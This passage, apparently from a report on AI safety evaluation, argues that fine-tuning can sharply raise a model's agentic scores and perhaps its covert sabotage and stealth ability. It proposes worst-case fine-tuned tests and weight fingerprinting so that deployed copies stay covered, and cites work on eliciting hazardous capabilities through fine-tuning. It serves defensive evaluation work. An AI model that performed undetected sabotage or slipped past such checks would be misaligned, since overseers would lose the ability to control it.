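| Tau2-Telecom (customer support with tools) | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |

The three models have the same architecture, the same pretraining and nearly the same score on science questions, but Rufus-Air scored 1.7 times as high as the original developer's version on Terminal-Bench and almost three times as high on Tau2-Telecom. A developer who compared only architecture, pretraining and science scores would have missed these differences. If training raised undetected success by a factor of 1.7, the bound of 3.6 percent in the earlier example would rise to about 6.1 percent, and the model would no longer be covered.

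How much a model gains depends on the kind of training. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), training on worked examples raised a model's score on programming olympiad problems from 21.7 to 46.7 percent. Reinforcement learning then added less than two percentage points.

A small team can achieve large gains. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026), written by a team of seven, reports raising open-weight models' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by an average of 24 percent. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), fine-tuning closed 25 to 39 percent of the gap between open models and a stronger model on hazardous chemistry tasks.

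None of these projects measured covert capabilities, so the size of the effect on stealth or sabotage is unknown. Some of the effect seems likely to carry over, because a model has to be competent at command-line work before it can do a second, secret task alongside it. A developer should therefore treat a fine-tuned model as new, even if the training had an innocent purpose.

A company that fine-tunes a model every week could test one deliberately extreme version to avoid retesting after each round. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this there, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global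 AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning.

To decide coverage this way, the company would train one copy intensively on the covert-capability tests and check that it stayed below every ceiling. If it did, milder fine-tuning on similar data would need no new test. Training on the tests may exaggerate the copy's skill, but for a new model that makes the check stricter. The larger risk is that training methods improve and the company's worst case becomes outdated.

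A company that only runs a downloaded model needs to check that its own copy is the version that passed the evaluation, but it can ignore what other people do to theirs. It can check by comparing a digital fingerprint of its model's weights with that of the tested version. If the fingerprints differ and nobody can explain why, the company should treat the model as untested.
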